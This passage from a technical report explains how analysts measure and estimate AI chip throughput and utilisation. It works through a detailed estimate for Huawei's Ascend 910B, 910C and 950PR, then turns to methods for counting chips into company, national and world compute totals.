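The peak is the total for all the chips in the job. The numerator leaves out extra work, such as recalculating results that the software discarded to save memory. MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that GPU utilisation can stay high while the chip waits for memory.

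*EvoSkillRec* (2026) contains all the numbers needed for an example. Its authors trained a recommendation model on six of NVIDIA's A800s, which have the same 312 TFLOP/s peak as the A100. Each GPU processed 8,192 samples in 107.5 milliseconds, at 58.67 million operations per sample:

MFU = (8,192 × 58.67 million) / (312 trillion × 0.1075) = 1.43 per cent.

Such models spend much of their time looking up entries in large tables, which requires little arithmetic.

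For language models, analysts usually calculate the operations from the model's size. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) counts six operations per token for each active parameter in training and two when running the model, plus a term for attention. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. For the attention term, *CCL-Bench 1.0* counts every pair of tokens, while *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts only the half that a language model needs, because each token is compared only with earlier ones. For a typical model with layers 4,096 numbers wide and texts of 4,096 tokens, counting every pair makes the MFU about 8 per cent higher, for example 43 per cent instead of 40.

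### Measured values from 2025 and 2026

The measurements for NVIDIA's chips in the next table come from three sources. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that Reflection, an AI company, trained on B300s. *Mecellem Models* (2026) covers two small models for Turkish legal text. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives 368 TFLOP/s per H100 for DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit arithmetic, which appears in the table as a percentage of the peak. Where a row has two values separated by "to", the second is the value after software improvements.

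| Source | Model parameters | Hardware | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 501 billion, 23 billion active | B300, 16-bit peak | 21% |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 1,024 H100s, 8-bit | 19% |
| *Mecellem Models* | 1.7 billion | up to 400 H100s, 16-bit peak | 20–21% |
| *Mecellem Models* | 4 billion | H100, 16-bit peak | 19% |
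| *Pangu Ultra* | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend chips | 43% to 52% |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | 718 billion, mixture of experts | about 6,000 Ascend chips | 30% |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | 1.6 trillion, mixture of experts | Ascend 910C | 12% to 34% |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 128 Ascend 910C dies, 16-bit | 36% or 48%, depending on software |

Comparable recent values for Google's TPUs are scarce. Google Cloud recommends measuring MFU, but the benchmark figures in its guide are for hypothetical chips. In 2022 Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model reached an MFU of 46 per cent on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. In 2024 Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s. Both companies used 16-bit arithmetic.

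MFU compares a chip with its own peak, and a chip with less arithmetic capacity is easier to keep busy, so the higher percentages for Huawei's chips do not mean that the chips are faster. Sun and colleagues used a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s per die, so their 48 per cent is about 170 TFLOP/s per die. The 21 per cent in the Beam report is about 470 TFLOP/s per B300. The models also differ, and mixtures of experts are harder to run efficiently than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Huawei staff produced three of the four Ascend results, and Huawei has an interest in showing that its chips work well.

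MFU also depends on which peak is used. The 368 TFLOP/s for DeepSeek-V3 is 19 per cent of the H100's 8-bit peak but 37 per cent of its 16-bit peak, so an MFU without a stated precision can be wrong by a factor of two.

### Software and failures

The Ascend results show how much software matters. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on the same kind of hardware with two software systems, and one was 34 per cent faster than the other, though they ran each system only once and with slightly different settings. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled its MFU by dividing the work better, improving coordination with the servers' CPUs and using faster programs for individual calculations. Before these changes, some attention calculations used only about a tenth of the capacity of the circuits that performed them.

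Software for running models can lag as well. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Its developers maintain it separately and have rewritten much of the original. It supports only some of the features available on NVIDIA's chips.

Failures lower average throughput over a long job. A training run usually stops when one chip fails, and the operators restart it from the last saved copy of the model. In 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, but still kept the job running productively more than 90 per cent of the time. Beam's MFU falls from 21 to 18 per cent when the calculation includes the slow periods after restarts. Published values often leave such periods out. The Mecellem figures, for example, exclude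 time spent saving and testing the model.

### What an outside analyst can bound

An analyst can often work out a chip's memory bandwidth from its package:

**memory bandwidth = number of HBM stacks × data connections per stack × bits per second per connection ÷ 8**

HBM3 memory has 1,024 data connections per stack. At 5.2 gigabits per second per connection, five stacks provide 3.3 terabytes per second, close to the H100's 3.35. Six stacks at the same speed would provide 4.0 terabytes per second, the H20's published figure, which suggests that the H20 uses all six memory positions in the package.

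A photograph or X-ray can show the number of memory stacks but not their speed. The HBM3 standard allows up to 6.4 gigabits per second per pin. Assuming that maximum for the H100 gives 4.1 terabytes per second, which is 22 per cent too high but still a valid upper bound. Link bandwidth is harder to establish from the silicon alone, because a maker can restrict the links without changing the die. NVIDIA did this with the A800, whose links are slower than the A100's.

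For the fictional accelerator with the 600-square-millimetre die, suppose X-rays show four HBM3 stacks and the memory runs at 5.2 gigabits per second per pin. Its memory bandwidth would then be about 2.7 terabytes per second. Even if its peak is 600 TFLOP/s, four times the H20's, it should generate text for a single user at about two-thirds of the H20's speed. For training, an MFU of 20 to 50 per cent would give 120 to 300 TFLOP/s.

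That training range is so wide because you can't tell from the hardware how good the software is or which number formats will work for a model. If a model works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the H100's peak doubles and the chip has half as many bytes of weights to read, but only tests on the model can show whether its answers remain good enough. Detailed knowledge of the chip reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Huawei's Pangu team built a simulator from its own hardware data and predicted that one training step would take 15.5 seconds, but it took 17.2.

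### The dispute over peak throughput

Critics argue that peak throughput is the wrong measure for inference, because text generation depends more on memory. Liu calculates that an H20 using 80 per cent of its memory bandwidth to serve 64 users would have an MFU of only 12 per cent, even with efficient software. Peak throughput also ranks the H100 above the H20, although the H20 is faster for some inference work. Google Cloud, which sells access to accelerators, recommends comparing chips by the tokens they process per second and per dollar on the same model.

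Arithmetic throughput has also grown faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while their 16-bit throughput doubled every 1.43 years. At those rates, the ridge point, or the number of operations per byte needed to reach peak throughput, doubles about every 2.5 years. It rose from 153 for the 80-gigabyte A100 to 295 for the H100, but then fell slightly to about 281 for the B200, which has 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

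Defenders of peak throughput reply that training and prompt processing consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which are usually limited by arithmetic. *Compression Trinity* (2026) distinguishes training from text generation on this basis. Peak throughput is also a hard upper bound for every workload, and analysts can compare it across chips without running any software. Tokens per second depend on the model, the number of users and the quality of the software, and a TPU would look worse running gpt-oss-120B than running a model designed for TPUs.

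The reply is strongest for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Reflection used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks to generate more than 100 million such attempts for Beam. Peak throughput still limits this kind of training, but memory bandwidth may limit it more while the model generates text.

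Peak throughput is a reasonable common unit for training capacity, provided the analyst states the precision and the assumed utilisation. For inference, an estimate should also give memory bandwidth.

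## A full estimate for Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are a useful test of these methods. Huawei publishes throughput figures, but it is under US sanctions and has reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal what it can make. Published figures for the Ascend 910B, from 2022, range from 256 to 400 TFLOP/s. The 910B has one compute die, and its successor, the 910C, has two.

The estimate below treats the throughput of both chips as unknown, then compares the result with Huawei's figures. It covers the dense 16-bit rate of the matrix units, which Huawei calls cube units. It leaves out the vector units, which do much the same work as a GPU's general-purpose cores.

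### The physical evidence

The analyst Kurnal published unofficial images of the 910B's compute die. The die measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or 666 square millimetres, and has 25 AI cores, according to *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* (Tom's Hardware). Epoch AI gives about 665 square millimetres for each die of the 910C, but that figure may come from the same images.

An earlier guess at the die size was much too low. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw in Huawei's technical documents that the 910B had fewer active cores than the first Ascend 910 of 2019. It inferred that the new die was about the same size as the old one (456 square millimetres) or smaller, and calculated 422 square millimetres as an example of a smaller die. The die in the photographs is 58 per cent larger than that example. Much of the extra area probably holds memory, since the shared cache grew from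 32 to 192 megabytes.

Sources disagree about who made the dies. Tom's Hardware says SMIC made them on its N+1 process, while CSET says SMIC used its N+2 process. TechPowerUp quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that TSMC made "the vast majority" of both chips on its 7 nm process. Strom reports in *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C* that a TechInsights teardown also found TSMC parts. All these processes are 7 nm-class, so the disagreement hardly affects the throughput estimate.

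The number of dies in the 910C matters far more, and early observers got it wrong. Tom's Hardware first thought the chip had one compute die, and corrected this in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. CSET saw the core count in Huawei's documents fall from 50 to 24 and concluded that Huawei had cut the 910C back to the level of the 910B. The later documents may have listed the cores of only one die. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Huawei and so should know the design, describe a chip with two identical dies and eight memory stacks in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Each die has 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores. *AMLA* (2025) gives the same core counts.

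Power is the least reliable input. EvoKernel Specs' *昇腾 910B*, a page in a specification database, lists 400 watts for the 910B, but it also lists 32 cores, the number on the first Ascend 910. For the 910C, this estimate uses twice the 910B's power, or 800 watts. Tom's Hardware puts the power of Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system at about four times that of NVIDIA's GB200 rack. If that rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts, the Huawei system uses about 1,460 watts per accelerator. That figure also covers processors, switches and optical links, so 800 watts for the chip alone is plausible.

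| Input | 910B | 910C | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | Good: Huawei's own engineers describe them |
| Area per die | 666 mm² | assumed the same | Fair: unofficial photographs |
| Process | 7 nm class | 7 nm class | Good for the class, disputed for the foundry |
| Matrix cores per die | 25 present, 20 to 25 enabled | 24 enabled | Good: photographs and Huawei's documents |
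| HBM | 4 stacks, 64 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 8 stacks, 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | Good: several documents agree |
| Transistors | not published | about 53 billion in press reports | Poor: unclear whether for one die or two |
| Power | 400 W | assumed 800 W | Poor: one database, with other errors |

Better physical evidence exists, but it is available only to subscribers. TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C, a year after analysing the 910B's die.

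### Four separate estimates

Each method below gives a low and a high value for one die. The middle value is the square root of their product, which suits errors that multiply a result instead of adding to it.

The area estimate uses the five 7 nm accelerators compared earlier and the first Ascend 910 as reference chips. The MI100 has the lowest compute density, at 0.25 TFLOP/s per square millimetre. The first Ascend 910 has the highest, at 0.70, based on the 320 TFLOP/s that CSET reports for its fastest version. This is a generous upper limit because that chip had its input-output circuits on a separate die. Multiplying these densities by 666 square millimetres gives 166 to 466 TFLOP/s.

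The transistor estimate also has to start from the area, because Huawei hasn't published a count. At the effective densities of other 7 nm accelerators, 34 to 78 million transistors per square millimetre, the die would have 23 to 52 billion transistors. Throughput on these chips ranges from 4.2 to 12.5 TFLOP/s per billion transistors, so the estimate is 95 to 649 TFLOP/s. The press figure of 53 billion transistors doesn't help much, because it could refer to one die or both. If it refers to one, the density would be slightly above that of any of the reference chips. If it refers to both, the transistor count per die and the estimate fall by half.

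Counting the chip's arithmetic units requires knowing the width of each matrix core. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) describes the 910B's matrix unit as multiplying two 16×16 matrices per cycle, which takes 16³, or 4,096, multiply-accumulates. TechInsights gives the same width for the first Ascend 910, with 32 cores at 1.0 GHz. The formula yields 262 TFLOP/s for that chip, close to the 256 TFLOP/s in *SGEMM-cube* (2025).

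The large accelerators discussed earlier have clocks from 1.05 to 2.1 GHz. For the 910B, 20 enabled cores at the lowest clock would give 172 TFLOP/s, and 25 at the highest would give 430. CSET's clock speeds for the 910B span a much narrower range. However, Huawei's documents listed 1.65 GHz for a version called the 910B3, and CSET changed this to 1.8 GHz because only the higher clock reproduced the stated throughput. The 1.8 GHz clock is therefore not an independent check on that throughput.

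The power estimate divides 400 watts by the energy per operation of other 7 nm chips, which ranges from 0.70 pJ for the TPU v4 to 1.62 pJ for the MI100. This gives 247 to 571 TFLOP/s. Doubling each result gives the estimate for the 910C.

| Method | 910B low | 910B middle | 910B high | 910C low | 910C middle | 910C high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 166 | 278 | 466 | 333 | 557 | 932 |
| Transistor count | 95 | 248 | 649 | 190 | 497 | 1,298 |
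| Units × clock | 172 | 272 | 430 | 344 | 544 | 860 |
| Power | 247 | 376 | 571 | 494 | 751 | 1,143 |

### Combining the estimates

If all four high values are true upper bounds, the chip's performance can't exceed the lowest of them, which is 430 TFLOP/s for the 910B and 860 TFLOP/s for the 910C. This bound depends on a die having at most 25 cores of the stated width and a clock speed of at most 2.1 GHz.

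The low values come from ordinary chips of the period, so a restricted chip such as the H20 can fall below them.

The analyst can average the estimates to get a best guess, but only after checking which of them share assumptions. The transistor estimate multiplies the die area used in the area estimate by a transistor density and a throughput per transistor. For any single reference chip, the product of those two factors is its throughput per square millimetre, which the area estimate already uses. The transistor estimate therefore adds no information, and taking the factors from different chips only widens its range. It would become useful if a laboratory counted or closely estimated the transistors on this die.

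For two estimates with the same percentage error σ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the error of their average is

**σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)**

Averaging two independent estimates that are each uncertain by 30 per cent reduces the uncertainty to 21 per cent. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces it only to 29 per cent.

The area and power estimates are partly correlated because they use some of the same reference chips. If Huawei's designers were better at building matrix units than AMD's and NVIDIA's, both estimates would be too low. The unit count avoids this problem, since it depends on Huawei's own core design.

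The analyst assumes that each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, except that the 400-watt figure could be wrong by a factor of 1.25 either way and the unit count follows the slightly narrower range worked out below. The analyst leaves out the transistor estimate, gives more weight to narrower ranges and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between area and power. This gives about 295 TFLOP/s for the 910B, with a 90% range of 224 to 390, and 590 for the 910C, with a range of 448 to 779. The 910C's range is proportionally as wide because its two dies have the same design, so an error in the estimate for one applies to both.

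The correlation of 0.5 is a judgement, but it matters little here, since a correlation of zero would narrow the 910B's range only to 233 to 385. An analyst who counted the area estimate twice, once as "area" and once as "transistors", and treated all the entries as independent would wrongly narrow the range more, to 235 to 370.

### A simulation of the uncertain inputs

A simulation shows how the uncertainties in a formula combine. For the unit count, a computer picks a number of enabled cores and a clock speed at random from their plausible ranges and multiplies them by 8,192 operations per core per cycle. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and sorts the results. The middle result is the best guess, and the results left after removing the lowest and highest 5% give the 90% range. If two methods share an input, such as die area, the program has to use the same random value for both in each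 round, because separate values would treat the shared error as two independent errors.

When every input is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the analyst can calculate the answer directly. The squared spreads of the inputs' logarithms add up, and each input's share of the total is its contribution to the uncertainty. The next table gives the results for one 910B die in three situations. The 1.5 to 1.8 GHz range covers the clocks in Huawei's documents. In the last row, the analyst doesn't know the core's width and allows for anything from half to twice the 4,096 multiply-accumulates.

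| Knowledge of the chip | 90% range, TFLOP/s | Share from cores | Share from clock | Share from width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width known, clock 1.05 to 2.1 GHz | 189 to 391 | 9% | 91% | – |
| Width known, clock 1.5 to 1.8 GHz | 261 to 348 | 60% | 40% | – |
| Width unknown, clock 1.05 to 2.1 GHz | 124 to 595 | 2% | 20% | 78% |

Once the width is known, the clock is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate, so someone with one hour of access to a 910B should measure its clock under load before counting its cores. If the clock is limited to its documented values, the main unknown is how many cores Huawei enabled on that version. Neither measurement would help much without the width.

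### Comparison with Huawei's figures

CSET found at least four versions of the 910B in Huawei's documents, with 20 to 25 active cores. Their stated peaks include 280, 313 and 400 TFLOP/s. The estimate of 295 TFLOP/s falls between the peaks of the 910B4 (280) and the 910B3 (313), but these figures don't measure quite the same thing.

CSET found that Huawei includes the vector units in the 910B's peak. Huawei's formula uses 8,704 operations per core per cycle, 8,192 of them from the matrix unit. For the first Ascend 910, Huawei counted only the matrix units. CSET attributes a quarter of the increase between the two generations, from 320 to 400 TFLOP/s, to this change. Without the vector units, the 910B's stated peaks fall by 6 per cent, to 264, 295 and 376 TFLOP/s. All three are within the estimated range of 224 to 390 TFLOP/s. The range that counted the area estimate twice would have excluded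 the fastest version.

Huawei states a peak of 752 TFLOP/s for the 910C, or 376 per die. Zuo and colleagues report performance results consistent with this. In their test, a 910C processes 5,655 prompt tokens per second, or 3.76 for each TFLOP/s of its peak, which implies a peak of 1,504. This is twice 752 because the test used mostly 8-bit arithmetic.

The unit count explains the figure exactly:

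24 cores × 8,704 operations × 1.8 GHz = 376 TFLOP/s.

The matrix units alone give 354 per die and 708 for the package. Sun and colleagues, who measured utilisation on the same dies, used a peak of about 353, so they apparently left out the vector units. Tom's Hardware's figure of 780 for the 910C is close to what 25 cores per die would give at the same clock. The estimate of 590 is 17 per cent below the matrix-only 708, but its range of 448 to 779 includes both 708 and Huawei's stated 752.

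Other published figures for the 910B seem to belong to its predecessor. *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) lists the 910B at 256 TFLOP/s, the rate that *SGEMM-cube* lists for the first Ascend 910. EvoKernel Specs lists it at 320 TFLOP/s, the rate of the fastest first-generation version. Such mistakes are easy to make because the product names are similar, and one first-generation version is even called the "910 B", with a space.

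xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* made its own estimate from silicon area and expected the 910B's throughput to grow by about 25 per cent. The die area actually grew by 46 per cent. Scaling the first chip's 256 TFLOP/s by that ratio gives 373, close to the fastest 910B's matrix-only 376, although the number of cores fell. The higher clock happened to make up for the area that went to cache.

### What the benchmarks add

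Zuo and colleagues timed large 8-bit matrix multiplications on a single 910C die and reported 77 to 83 per cent of the peak. If they divided by the stated 752 TOPS, their best result was 622 TOPS. In a 16-bit attention calculation they reached 65 per cent, or about 246 TFLOP/s. The implied speed would be 231 TFLOP/s if they left the vector units out of the peak. Percentages alone can't confirm a peak, because the reader has to assume the peak to calculate the measured speed.

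The token rate gives a lower bound on the 910C's 8-bit throughput that doesn't depend on Huawei's stated peak. The model in the test, DeepSeek-R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 74 billion operations per token. At 5,655 tokens per second, each chip performed at least 418 trillion useful operations per second, only 28 per cent of the stated peak. Anyone renting the system from Huawei's cloud service could repeat the measurement. Zuo and colleagues' headline result of 6,688 tokens per second is less suitable because it is a projection for a perfectly balanced load.

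The main evidence from outside Huawei comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. According to xpu.pub, DeepSeek's reports, since deleted, put the 910C at 60 per cent of the H100's speed. Sixty per cent of the H100's peak is 593 TFLOP/s, almost exactly the estimate of 590. The match is only weak support for the estimate, because the reports concerned running models, not peak arithmetic, and their details aren't available.

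*Ascend to Science* (2026), which examines the Ascend 910 family for scientific computing, notes that the matrix cores reach very high throughput only on regular blocks of data with enough arithmetic per byte. A benchmark result well below 708 TFLOP/s would therefore not disprove Huawei's figure. A careful independent test of large 16-bit matrix multiplications could raise the lower bound enough to confirm most of Huawei's figure.

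### Would the method expose a false claim?

Suppose Huawei's matrix-only figures are true. A claim 1.5 times too high would give the 910C 1,062 TFLOP/s, and one three times too high would give it 2,124. Each upper bound catches an exaggeration only if the claim exceeds it:

| Upper bound from | Smallest exaggeration it catches, 910C | Smallest exaggeration it catches, slowest 910B |
|---|---|---|
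| Units × clock | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Area | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Power | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Transistor count | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |

All four methods would expose a threefold exaggeration of either chip's performance. On the 910C, the exaggerated figure would require a clock of 5.4 GHz and only 0.38 pJ per operation, less than the much newer B200 uses. The power bound is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the assumed 800 watts. An analyst who knew only the system's 1,460 watts per accelerator would get a bound of about 2,090 TFLOP/s, only slightly below the false claim.

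A claim 1.5 times too high is harder to detect. For the 910C, it would require a clock of 2.7 GHz, well above that of any comparable chip, so the unit count would give strong grounds for doubt. The claim would also exceed the area bound by 14 per cent, but a somewhat better layout than the reference chips have could explain that. For the slowest 910B, none of the methods would detect the error. The false figure would be 396 TFLOP/s, which a die with all 25 cores enabled could reach at 1.93 GHz. The analyst would have to know that this version has only 20 active cores to expose the claim.

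A stricter upper bound would catch smaller exaggerations but could reject true claims. Without the first Ascend 910 among the reference chips, the highest 7 nm compute density would be 0.56, and the area bound for a 910B would drop to 373 TFLOP/s, just below the matrix-only peak of the fastest version. An error in the physical evidence can also lead to rejecting a true claim. Someone who still believed that the 910C had one compute die would have set its upper bound at 430 TFLOP/s and wrongly concluded that Huawei overstated its throughput by at least 1.7 times.

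### The Ascend 950PR

Huawei began selling the Ascend 950PR in 2026 in an accelerator card called the Atlas 350. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) gives the card's peak 4-bit performance as 1.56 petaFLOP/s. Its power limit is 600 watts.

Less physical evidence is public for this chip. Epoch AI says it has two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, made on SMIC's N+3 process, and that a purported image of the package also seems to show two input-output dies. Epoch AI suspects that the memory isn't true HBM, partly because the large modules that look like memory sit too far from the compute dies. Nobody has published a die photograph that outsiders could use to count cores, so any core count has to come from Huawei.

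If each die measures 350 to 450 square millimetres, the two dies total 700 to 900. N+3 falls between the processes of the A100 and the H100 in nominal density, so the compute density could range from the MI100's 0.25 TFLOP/s per square millimetre to the H100's 1.21. Multiplying area by density gives 175 to 1,089 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The power estimate, using 0.44 to 1.62 pJ per operation, gives 370 to 1,364 TFLOP/s.

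Huawei's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, so the analyst also has to guess how much faster the chip is at 4 bits than at 16. A chip that has to run 4-bit arithmetic on its 8-bit circuits is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 16, while NVIDIA's B300 is six times as fast.

| Estimate, TFLOP/s | 910B | High ÷ low | 950PR | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, 16-bit | 166 to 466 | 2.8 | 175 to 1,089 | 6.2 |
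| Power, 16-bit | 247 to 571 | 2.3 | 370 to 1,364 | 3.7 |
| Combined, 16-bit | 224 to 390 | 1.7 | 344 to 1,089 | 3.2 |
| Combined, 4-bit | – | – | 970 to 5,180 | 5.3 |

The area bound lowers the top of the combined 16-bit range from 1,219 to 1,089. Huawei's 4-bit figure of 1,560 fits easily. Figures of 2,340 or 4,680 would also fit, so the method couldn't detect an exaggeration of 1.5 or 3 times.

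Huawei lists a server with eight Ascend 950DTs, which use the same compute dies as the 950PR, at 12.48 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, 6.43 for 8-bit and 3.40 for 16-bit. Per chip, that is 1,560, 804 and 425 TFLOP/s. The rate doesn't quite double each time the number of bits halves, probably again because of the vector units. If the matrix units reach 378 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and double with each halving, while the vector units add a constant 47, the totals match all three figures to within 1 TFLOP/s. Exaggerating the 378 threefold would give 1,134 TFLOP/s, just above the area bound.

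Loose reporting can still mislead readers about this chip. Tom's Hardware relays Huawei's claim that the card's 4-bit throughput is 2.87 times that of the H20. That is the ratio of their 16-bit rates, 425 and 148 teraFLOP/s, so the claim probably applies to 16-bit work. The chip's 4-bit rating also varies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 950PR at 2 petaFLOP/s, 28 per cent more than the Atlas 350 delivers. Huawei rates a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs at 114.1 petaFLOP/s, or 1.78 per chip, compared with 1.56 per chip in the eight-chip server. Huawei sells the design with 28, 32 or 36 matrix cores enabled, and the three ratings of 1.56, 1.78 and 2 petaFLOP/s are almost exactly proportional to those core counts.

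## Adding chips up into company, national and world totals

Multiplying a chip's throughput by the number of chips gives the computing power of a company, a country or the world. Makers rarely publish chip counts, so analysts estimate them from sales, manufacturing or electricity use. Errors in these counts are often larger than errors in the throughput of each chip.

### H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean much, so analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. The A100's 8-bit rate is 624 trillion, so a million A100s count as about 315,000 H100e.

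Epoch AI chose 8-bit rates because it understands that major laboratories now train and run models in 8-bit formats. For a chip without 8-bit support, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit rate. An analyst could also compare chips at 16 bits, or by total processing performance (TPP), which the export rules define as rate times bit width. The table shows how many H100e one chip is worth under each method. The Siyuan 590 is the main accelerator of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer.

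| Chip | By 16-bit rate | By 8-bit rate | By TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 3.41 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The methods mostly agree, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the rate. The V100's tensor cores have no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI's rule halves its value. The Siyuan 590's three values come from separate reports. They can't all be right, because the reported 16-bit rate of 345 TFLOP/s would give a TPP of at least 5,520, but the reported TPP is 4,493.

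The B300 matters most for the world total because NVIDIA sells so many of them. Its fast 4-bit format gives it a high TPP. NVIDIA sells most B200s and B300s in systems called GB200 and GB300, in which each GPU is rated about 10 per cent higher, or 2.53 H100e. Epoch AI puts spending on GB300s in 2025 at about $65 billion, enough to buy 1.5 million at roughly $43,000 each. They count as 3.8 million H100e by 8-bit rate and 5.7 million by TPP. The difference of 1.9 million is about a tenth of all the AI compute that Epoch AI counts worldwide at the end of 2025.

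### Revenue divided by price

The sales method works best for companies that sell chips openly:

**H100e sold = revenue from a chip ÷ average price × H100e per chip**

NVIDIA reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, using remarks in the company's earnings reports, then divides each model's share by prices from the press and analysts to estimate the number of chips. An error in the price changes the count by a similar percentage. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to H100s and H200s up to October 2025, which is 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

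NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on shipment estimates when he said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and six million GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the six million GPUs are three million packages. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million H100-generation chips and 2.54 million Blackwell packages. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell package, NVIDIA's figures add up to 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million, which is 7 per cent lower. Treating Huang's six million as packages would give 19.2 million H100e, two-thirds too many.

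An analyst can't use a single price per H100e to convert all spending on AI chips into compute. At 2025 prices, a billion dollars bought about 38,000 H100e of H100s, 12,000 of H20s or 168,000 of Amazon's Trainium2. Amazon designs the Trainium2 itself and pays close to the cost of production, whereas NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's profit margin.

For Google's TPUs, even the revenue is an estimate. Google buys them from Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Broadcom said about 65 per cent of this came from custom accelerators, and analysts attribute roughly 90 per cent of that share to Google, or about $12 billion. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the die, memory, packaging and other parts and assumes a profit margin for Broadcom. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50 per cent margin and $2,857 at 65 per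 cent. For the v7, the newest TPU in the data, Epoch AI's central estimate is $12,000, while one research firm has estimated $8,000.

Estimates of a company's chip count can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, by starting from about a million chips at two large sites and guessing what share of the total those sites held. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. In H100e, Epoch AI's estimate was 1.6 million and Amazon's figure is 0.9 million.

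### Wafers, memory and packaging

An analyst can also start at the factory. The number of finished chips can't exceed what the scarcest input allows:

**chips ≤ the smallest of**
- **wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip**
- **HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip**
- **packaging capacity ÷ packaging per chip**

Dividing TSMC's published revenue from each process by the price of a wafer gives the number of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $10.1 billion from its 5 nm generation, which is 576,000 wafers at $17,500 each. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity, which puts the world total for all of 2025 at about 2.4 million wafers. At 42 saleable dies per wafer, the middle case in the earlier yield calculation, those wafers could have supplied about 100 million H100s.

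Memory supply gives a much lower limit. Buyers spent about $35 billion on HBM in 2025, which at $15 per gigabyte is about 2.3 billion gigabytes. That is enough for 29 million H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 17 million H200s with 141. The two chips have the same peak throughput, so the limit on total compute depends heavily on which one the maker builds.

TSMC's CoWoS process, which joins compute dies to HBM in one package, was scarce too. NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced logic, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Phones, computers and other products used most of the remaining logic wafers, so a foundry's wafer count is a poor basis for estimating AI chip output unless its customers are known.

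Manufacturing and sales totals for the same quarter also include different chips. Epoch AI assumes that a factory finishes the compute die about ten weeks before the sale and starts packaging about eight weeks before it. Makers also hold unsold stock, which belongs in a manufacturing total but not in a sales total. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, mostly for Chinese customers who were waiting for export approval.

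### From a site's electricity to its chips

For a data centre whose owner won't say what is inside, electricity may be the best evidence. Epoch AI estimates the power of a cluster of AI chips as

**power = chip TDP × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE**

The 1.82 covers processors, switches, storage and other equipment in the computer room, and comes from NVIDIA's specifications for an eight-GPU H100 server. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, also accounts for cooling and electrical losses. It averaged 1.14 across specialised AI data centres in the United States in 2023.

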